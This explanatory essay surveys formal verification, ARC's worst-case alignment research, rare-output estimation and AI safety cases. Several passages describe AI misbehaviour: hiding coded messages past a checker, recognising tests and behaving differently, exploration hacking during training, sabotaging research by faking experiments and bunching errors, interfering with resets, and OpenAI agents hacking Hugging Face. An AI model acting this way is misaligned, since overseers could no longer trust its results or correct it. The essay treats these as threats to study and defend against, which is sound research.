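ARIA committed £59 million over four years to Safeguarded AI, a program directed by Dalrymple. The program's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centered on a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI would do much of the building. Some models would help experts write world models and specifications, others would search for proofs, and a training process would turn a powerful model into a network that was easier to verify. Dalrymple planned a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as grid balancing.

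He also had a political aim. He modeled AI competition as a game in which each player could promise to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that the players could rationally agree to this if it would make powerful AI safe to release within 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. He hoped a successful program would convince them that both conditions held.

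In 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant for all of the program's machine-learning research, with a deadline of October 1, but stopped the competition close to that date. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway, and he had already thought it likely that he would reject every bid.

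ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. At the time, it gave faster AI progress as its only reason. In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program would instead try to improve societal resilience, largely by making critical software and infrastructure harder to attack.

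Cybersecurity came first, partly because results arrive sooner there than in physical systems. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet instead of dedicated wires for some connections. The American defense research agency DARPA had set a precedent with its HACMS program. The program's verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter, but proofs of this kind had always become much more laborious as systems grew. In the current funding call on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA seeks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it.

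ARIA thus kept proof as its standard but changed what it wanted to prove. The gatekeeper was supposed to limit what a powerful AI could do to the world. A firewall proof covers one piece of software, and it protects people from a dangerous AI only if the AI has to get through that software. Ammann still lists grid control as a later application.

### What cheap proofs change

ARIA's new plan depends on AI that can write proofs. In early 2025, Ammann and colleagues reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26 percent of a set of formal mathematics problems to solving 63 percent in a year (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). By May 2026, Ammann wrote, AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams once produced in months, and people's ability to check it had fallen behind.

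She wants AI to close that gap by writing proofs as well as programs. Today's proof software is designed for human users, so ARIA is paying for a replacement in which many agents can search for proofs in parallel and every stored theorem has a checked proof.

A small program checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents that write them. This makes writing proofs an unusually good task to delegate to AI. An AI that writes ordinary code can learn to pass the tests without doing the job, but a proof has to cover every case. Verifying software has long taken a lot of work by rare specialists, and AI that writes proofs could take over much of it.

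Making proofs easier to produce does not make their premises more reliable. In pure mathematics, the statement to be proved is often short. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can compare a formal version with that sentence in minutes. The corresponding statement about the power grid contains the whole world model and specification, and checking the proof would not reveal whether someone had left out the solar panels.

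Ammann expects people's attention to shift from proofs to specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding software that would help people examine both, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. AI could also look for situations where two proposed specifications conflict, or ask what solar panels do when the grid frequency drops. But an AI that wrote the whole world model could make mistakes or deliberately leave a gap. Ammann and colleagues therefore want narrow AI assistants to work with human experts on models that people can fully audit.

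### Can a model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed critique of the approach. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the code would run as designed, but nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk in place.

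Ammann and colleagues reply that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and a proof can use that limit even if the actual temperature is unknown. They call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it covers everything that can happen and probably much that can't. The grid model's "any loss up to 1.5 gigawatts" was meant to be a sound overapproximation.

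Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under their reply, does not believe that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful. For example, a model of the grid in which every power station can fail at once certainly covers what could really happen, but no controller could pass a test against it. Engineers have to set limits on the modeled failures that are wide enough to include the real ones but narrow enough to prove something. They may manage this for power stations, because they have decades of records on how those fail, but they have no comparable records of how a new and very capable AI affects the people around it.

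Ammann and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge assumptions they can read, but it helps less with assumptions nobody thought of. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have researchers list the dangers directly and argue about each one.

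The two sides disagree most concretely about screening DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that proves, for each DNA sequence someone wants to manufacture, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson thinks predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

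Ammann and colleagues would ask an easier question, which is whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Researchers would model each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch about 100 nanometers in radius. Because the test overapproximates, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann and colleagues admit that their larger plan for biological defense is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA.

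Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 framework, proposes something simpler in a comment on the same reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that. The board would judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would not address that question.

### Objections to the guarantee itself

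Some of the criticism doesn't apply to the approach as proposed. The 2024 definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure as well as a failure rate of zero, which Dickson accuses most advocates of promising. Ammann and colleagues largely agree with Hatfield-Dodds that large neural networks are far too big for anyone to verify, so they want to check what the AI proposes to do rather than its inner workings.

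Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world would at best be approximate and hold only for short periods. Ammann and colleagues answer that a short period can be enough if a simple backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next couple of steps. On the grid, the AI could use the batteries however it liked, provided it always left enough charge for the backup to handle a failed power station. This is much easier to prove than safety over a whole year, although the proof still depends on a correct model of what the backup can handle.

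A clever AI might also hide something, such as a coded message, in an answer that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann and colleagues would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice could convey at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer. A grid controller, for example, can usually choose among many safe settings. When there are several correct answers, Ammann and colleagues suggest a looser limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

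Dickson's last objection is that, even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine they receive is the one in the proof, free of hidden back doors and manufacturing defects. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a distant server. Ammann and colleagues would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but they accept that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

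Dickson also doubted that AI would help the program enough in time. He expected it to help with proofs, but thought that major help with models and specifications would come only from superintelligence, when it would be too late. The rise from 26 to 63 percent on formal mathematics problems supports his expectation about proofs. It is little evidence about models and specifications, because people had already decided what to prove in those problems.

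### How much of the danger can proof reach?

Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging complaint, written under the reply, is that advocates talk about closed and well-understood fields when explaining why their approach is feasible, but about the dangers of current and near-future AI when explaining why it matters. Much of that AI works in ordinary language among people. Ammann and colleagues concede much of this. They do not consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists already understand well.

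They respond that many narrow applications can add up. If verified software protected power, water and communications, a hostile person or AI would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software too, but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-specified software at many tasks, so companies will go on using models that no proof covers. Restricting AI to answering questions would not help for long either, since a few lines of code can turn a system that recommends actions into one that carries them out.

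He also called the program "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were already funding projects to test it. ARIA's cybersecurity teams may now provide a demonstration, since attackers will try to break what they build. Even a complete success would apply only to software with a precise specification, and would not show whether anyone can write such a specification for an AI agent that deals with people.

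## The Alignment Research Center and worst-case design

Dalrymple and colleagues would let a powerful AI act only when its actions come with a proof. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) started with a standard that sounds just as strict but requires no proof. Its researchers would accept a training method only if they could not think of a plausible way for it to go badly wrong.

### Propose, refute, repeat

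Christiano described his procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method prevents this usually depends on things nobody knows yet, such as what larger neural networks will learn and how they will behave in new situations. Christiano looks for methods that would work however those questions turn out. His research goes in a loop:

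1. Propose a training method.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned model, or has such a high safety tax that developers would choose something else.
3. Add detail to the story, to see whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story survives, repair the method or discard it, and start again.

Some stories fail at the third step. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, and its developers cannot connect the atoms to anything they care about. He noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But when he changed the story so that the AI used a simpler model that was still alien to humans, the same difficulty remained, and he resumed looking for a better method. The researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story has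 to be before Christiano gives up on a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

Christiano expected this process to produce, at best, convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than a proof of safety. Developers would then have to build and test the method, which he expected to take far more work than the theory. Worst-case analysis is thus a tool for finding designs quickly, and experiments could still expose problems nobody had imagined. He guessed that the chance of finding a method with no visible flaw was 25 to 50 percent. If every method failed, he hoped to learn what the failures had in common and so explain why alignment might be impossible, which he also counted as a kind of success.

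### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the best-known problem to come out of this approach, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI includes a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI takes a given action. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The predictor's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but people watching the predicted video will still see a diamond.

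To get at that information, the researchers add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on cases that people can judge, by asking "Is the diamond in the vault?" many times and rewarding the correct answer.

The intended reporter is a "direct translator", which reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and reports it. In the counterexample, the reporter instead learns to be a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe.

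| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right, so training on these cases does not favor the translator. If the third case ends up in the training data, people will mistakenly label it "yes" and the simulator will score higher.

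With more time, or with AI assistants that point out suspicious details, the people would catch the photograph and could label the third case correctly. But a reporter could learn to simulate a person with that much time and those assistants, and it would give a wrong answer the first time a trick fooled that person too. ARC concluded that most ways of improving the training data fail for this reason.

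ARC offered prizes for better ideas. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case because ARC could find a counterexample to every training strategy it had considered. The announcement left open whether these counterexamples would arise in practice. The exercise showed that rewarding answers cannot distinguish between two reporters that give the same answers wherever people can check, so a solution needs other evidence, such as how the reporter arrives at its answers.

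### Reasons to assume the worst

The reporter in the vault problem might become a human simulator just because that is easier to learn, even if it isn't hostile. This matters for Buck Shlegeris's question of when it makes sense to plan for the worst, because his reasons for doing so apply to different parts of an AI system.

The adversarial threat comes from a finished model that looks for gaps in people's checks and from outsiders who try to trick the model, not from the training process. An attack that seems far-fetched still counts, because a capable adversary will look for it anyway.

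Generality, the reason cryptographers have, is a better justification for the vault problem. Shlegeris gives the example of researchers who design a training method assuming that nobody can inspect a model's internals. They may expect good inspection tools to be developed, but they want an alternative in case the tools don't work.

Christiano adds that worst cases are often easier to think about. Researchers can use very simple hypothetical models to think of one way a method could fail, which takes much less time than working out how the method will usually behave.

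Another of Shlegeris's reasons for pessimistic planning concerns where extra work does the most good, and it applies only to optimists. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. The slope of the curve at probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent. Work that raised the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent would raise a 1 percent chance only to about 1.04 percent. People who expect things to go well should therefore prepare for situations somewhat worse than they expect, while those who expect catastrophe should concentrate on more hopeful ones.

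Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris does not think a terrorist is likely to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison it, but he suspects about 100 scenarios are as plausible as that. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39 percent. Finally, Ryan Greenblatt suggested to him that people's plans are generally too optimistic, which is a reason to lean toward pessimism but not to assume the worst.

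### Explanations short of proof

After the vault problem, ARC turned to the reasons behind a model's predictions. The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond on an ordinary day because the diamond will stay where it is, but during a theft it forecasts the same picture because someone will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed that researchers could tell these cases apart if they had an explanation of the ordinary forecasts. They would raise an alarm whenever that explanation did not account for a new forecast.

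This requires a precise definition of an explanation. A formal proof would qualify, but nobody can produce one for a large neural network. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but let researchers assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

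Prime numbers illustrate this. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n being prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and all the larger primes changes the estimate to about one in 325, which closely matches the actual count. The argument is not a proof, and someone could always find another connection that changes the estimate, but it explains why such pairs are as common as they are.

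ARC hopes to explain neural networks in the same way. Such an explanation includes a number, so researchers can also use it to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous. ARC thus moved from asking whether a failure is possible to asking how probable it is.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on a small scale, using three tiny language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model would produce next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs, too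 few for ordinary sampling to work.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the chosen token more common and then weights the results to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

The main alternative records the model's internal state just before the output for many inputs, and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then presumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the token.

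Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods scored better than the method based on independence, which beat a simple bell-curve estimate. The bell-curve estimate scored barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

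ARC stayed interested in the approach that importance sampling outperformed, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero. Treating the code as random immediately gives a good estimate. A deceptively aligned model might similarly misbehave only after some signal that testers could not produce. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model could receive in real use, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic.

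Their experiments were far from that goal. Each token of the input was chosen independently, unlike in real text. The "rare behavior" was a single token that a simple filter could block, whereas real catastrophes would probably involve long sequences of actions.

The scoring formula is also undefined for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a score that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize low guesses than high ones. It also introduced an estimator that approaches a rare event in stages, much as one could split a one-in-a-billion chance into nine successive one-in-ten chances. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, the new estimator did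 better than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When low guesses were penalized much more heavily, the independence method could do better because it tends to guess too high. A developer who has to show that catastrophe is rarer than some bound would have good reason to prefer an estimator with that bias.

### Estimating catastrophe without sampling

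ARC has since moved its theoretical work to simpler networks, as Jacob Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. Its goal is now more ambitious. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, ARC plans to record the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model further until the estimate was acceptably low.

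This amounts to high-probability safety, but ARC does not want the estimate to come from test results. It looks for "mechanistic" estimators, which never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Suppose you want to know how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 of them and find 520. Sampling suggests 52 percent. A mechanistic estimator might start from the presumption that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 checked numbers then provide no information about the rest, and the estimate is 50.000002 percent. The presumption could be wrong, but a deceptive model cannot distort such an estimate merely by behaving well in tests.

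ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random versions of the network. ARC's researchers have found such an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. Their algorithm calculates statistics of each layer's output from those of the layer before, and estimates a random network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC also reported progress on trained two-layer networks in *Competing with sampling* (2025). ARC and the company AIcrowd have launched a public contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks.

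The results for random networks leave the hardest part unsolved, because training adds structure to a network that the estimator has to take into account. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals no more than running it. In the worst case, a dangerous behavior would be hidden this way in a model's weights, and nobody could find it by studying the finished model. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and note each piece of structure as it appears.

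ARC does not apply its worst-case standard to the outside world. To find out how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, its researchers would collect examples, since nature has not been optimized to fool them. They reserve their suspicion for the model, in line with Shlegeris's argument about adversaries. ARC has made less progress on the alarm for suspicious explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

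### Is the worst case too hard?

Many people told Christiano in 2021 that he had set himself an impossible task, since any training method must fail under some conditions. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, likewise expected most such assumptions to make the problem unsolvable. The commenter had more hope that assumptions based on experiments would hold all the way to very advanced AI. Another comment cited the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

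Christiano wants an AI that does not turn on its developers in any possible world, but it need not make good predictions in all of them. In the discussion under *My research methodology*, he said he would have no reason to expect a bridge to survive the worst case. But a program for unzipping files should never start recording the user's keystrokes, whatever the file contains, and programmers can ensure this by writing the program correctly. He thinks egregious misalignment is more like the security flaw than the collapsing bridge. One commenter objected that known training methods would produce egregious misalignment by default. Christiano replied that careless programmers also produce insecure software by default, and that they can still avoid it.

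When he gets stuck, he can also make the problem easier by adding an assumption about the world and dropping the stories that violate it. This answers the charge that the task is impossible by definition, but a method is then only as reliable as the added assumptions, and someone has to check that they hold for real systems.

So far the critics have been right about how hard the problem is. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he was running the organization again, and he discussed with readers how to make a model track the diamond itself and not merely its appearance. He had some ideas but called them far from a complete story. He also acknowledged that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. AlgZoo, a set of networks ARC would like to explain, includes one with only 432 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models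 have billions or trillions.

It doesn't follow that the realistic problem is solvable. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. He thinks it more likely that they could work in principle, though developers might still apply them badly. He counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. His 2021 guess of 25 to 50 percent was for finding a method that looked sound on paper, with no deadline, so the two figures are not directly comparable. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

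If AI systems had to meet the worst-case standard before release, no current method would qualify. The standard is easier to defend as a way to choose some of the research to pursue. According to Patel's (2026) summary of an interview with Christiano that November, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The approaches most developers rely on could all fail for the same reason, if capable models learn to do whatever training rewards however people set up the training. ARC's methods are meant to work even then, so a 10 percent chance that they succeed is worth more than the same chance for another variation on the usual approach.

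## Safety cases and the claim that catastrophe is improbable

ARC hopes one day to calculate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators already have to give regulators numbers like this, and people who write AI safety cases borrowed the practice from them.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation target began with accident records. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 ways of failing catastrophically, and divided the risk equally among them. The US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that Navaie cites still uses the resulting figure of one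 in a billion per flight hour. This figure applies to each way of failing, such as a total loss of hydraulic power, not to the aircraft as a whole.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers check the figure by breaking the failure into parts they can measure rather than by flying. Suppose an airliner has three hydraulic systems, and records show that each fails about once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers also have to look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems. In 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, and 112 people died.

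Nuclear operators similarly base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps and valves and on staff mistakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Navaie adds that nuclear regulators want to know how uncertain the best estimate is, and that they require backup systems and continuous checks on the assumptions.

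AI developers lack accident records, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. A hydraulic pump built this year will fail much as last year's did, so the old records stay useful, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and people will use it for different work. No one can divide a neural network into parts with known, independent failure rates, either. Even in aviation, regulators prescribe how carefully developers must write and check ordinary software rather than asking for its failure rate.

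### What clean tests can show

Without such records, a developer might try to get the number from testing alone. Suppose a model causes a disaster with probability p on each task. Testers give it n independent tasks that are representative of real use, and nothing goes wrong. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident, the testers find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

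(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/n. For ten thousand tests, that limit is 0.0003. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate at that limit would still mean 300 disasters a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one failure.

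Running three billion tests could be feasible if each is a short question. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one question per second, would finish in five weeks. If each test were a 12-hour research project, the same thousand copies would need about 4,100 years. The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, the model may respond the same way to every version of a scenario, and the bound could be closer to 3/100 than to 3/10,000.

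All of this assumes that the model treats tests like real work. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes its actions have real consequences, and it recognizes 99 percent of tests. Then only 100 of the 10,000 tests are informative, and the bound rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. If the model recognizes every test, even three billion passes provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real. Testers usually don't know which of these situations they are in, and running more tests of the same kind won't help them find out, because a model that recognized the first 10,000 will probably recognize the next 10,000 too.

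ARC's work on estimating rare outputs is one attempt to get around this problem, and safety cases are another. A safety case combines test results with reasons to believe they will carry over to real use, or reasons to think the system is safe even if they don't.

### A research agent on trial

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to release. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that a structured explanation can help demonstrate safety to the people who make such decisions. Writers of a safety case start with a main claim and divide it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

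Buhl and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote the first detailed safety case sketch for alignment. The sketch is based on debate, and was also the first to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its main evidence. It concerns a hypothetical, slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labor. It then sends out a paper, and the company resets the data center. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking an experiment.

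The company trains the agent to be honest through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, supports an answer by splitting it into smaller claims. An opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. They then choose one claim, split it again, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human, or an AI that imitates one, to judge. Suppose the answer is that a new training method halves the number of dangerous responses. The prover might claim that the old and new models took the same test. If the estimator doubts this, the debate could end with a judge comparing two lines of a log file.

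The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is at work.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Playing well means reaching an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other way of playing. Theorists would have to prove that such debaters exist and don't need an unrealistic amount of computing power. Experimenters can check that further training no longer improves the debaters, but the debaters may have stopped improving because they are stuck or holding back. A model could hide a winning argument from people by never trying it, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking.

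Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back during training, and they call this a major gap. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't holding back. They also want researchers to build models that hack exploration on purpose, so that others can test countermeasures on them, and they expect to need new ways of looking inside models. They simply assume that the agent isn't capable enough to manipulate the training process itself.

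Nobody can check directly whether a superhuman agent's answers are honest, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge rules on every argument and counterargument. They expect this procedure to mostly reach the truth, but it would be impractical to run. A real debate follows only one path through the arguments, much as a single game of Go gives evidence about which player is stronger without covering every possible game.

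Theorists have to prove that debate reaches nearly the same answers as the full procedure. The main obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Under older rules, a dishonest debater could use one to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues hope that the prover-estimator rules make this a losing strategy, but the rules work only if the final answer stays the same when the estimator's probabilities change slightly. They had no evidence that research questions are stable in this sense, and left that part of the safety case blank. Unstable questions would get no answer, which would make the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

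Experimenters must measure how reliable the judges are. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but a bias shared by all the judges would not. Researchers could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, although judges who do well there might still be fooled elsewhere. In past experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Researchers have not found the same benefit when that advantage was small or absent, and most of the experiments used simple debates about a single set of reading-comprehension questions. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case. They call for studies of systematic human error and for new debate rules, including rules to catch a prover who changes a word's meaning between claims.

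To keep the agent honest while it works, the company continues to judge its actions by debate and retrain it. This is Christiano's low-stakes argument from earlier, with debate providing the training signal. The company would mostly need evidence about engineering, such as whether it retrains often enough and updates every copy. If a single action could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late. The company would then need evidence that the agent will not change its behavior outside training, which is much harder to get. Buhl and colleagues suggest judging many possible actions before the agent carries one out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

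To argue that damage would be limited, the sketch treats every error as the most harmful one available, because nobody can tell which errors the judges will miss. It then relies on experts to work out how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the answer is ten, the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and its error rate is 0.1 percent. It will make one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a deceptive agent might concentrate its errors in a few runs. If it made ten errors in one run and none in the next nine, its average would be the same, and it could sabotage one paper in ten.

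Besides an average error rate, the developer therefore needs evidence that the agent cannot choose when to make its errors. Resetting the data center makes it harder for separate runs to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. They were working on a way to stop errors that look harmless one at a time but add up to something harmful. They also asked what should count as a single "action" for an agent in a data center, since the calculation depends on that definition.

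### How much doubt an argument can carry

Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but would prefer to use probabilities in a real safety case. If reviewers gave each of the four claims a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 percent. The chance of catastrophe could be lower than the remaining 34 percent, because an agent with a flawed safety case may still be harmless.

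Doubt about a safety case's argument limits how small a risk the case can support. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but reviewers think there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case they put the risk at one in 1,000. Their overall estimate should then be about one in 100,000, almost all of it due to doubt about the argument. To support one in a billion, they would need to be nearly certain of every step, and the safety case sketch based on debate still has steps with no evidence.

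The sketch helped Buhl and colleagues decide what to work on and became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It delayed for longer certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, it restarted one large run on August 28, 2026 under new safety and security requirements.

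A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

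The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports what the documents should cover. The training team has to explain how it reviews its data and fixes flawed tasks that let the model earn rewards by cheating. It must also track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behavior, the problem that undermines the 3/n bound. The team has to show how it isolates the model and protects the surrounding research systems, including by continually attacking them itself. It also needs monitors that catch known kinds of misbehavior, and a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

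Another staff member then looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any member of the group can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also needs a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, for example if the company used it to grade other models.

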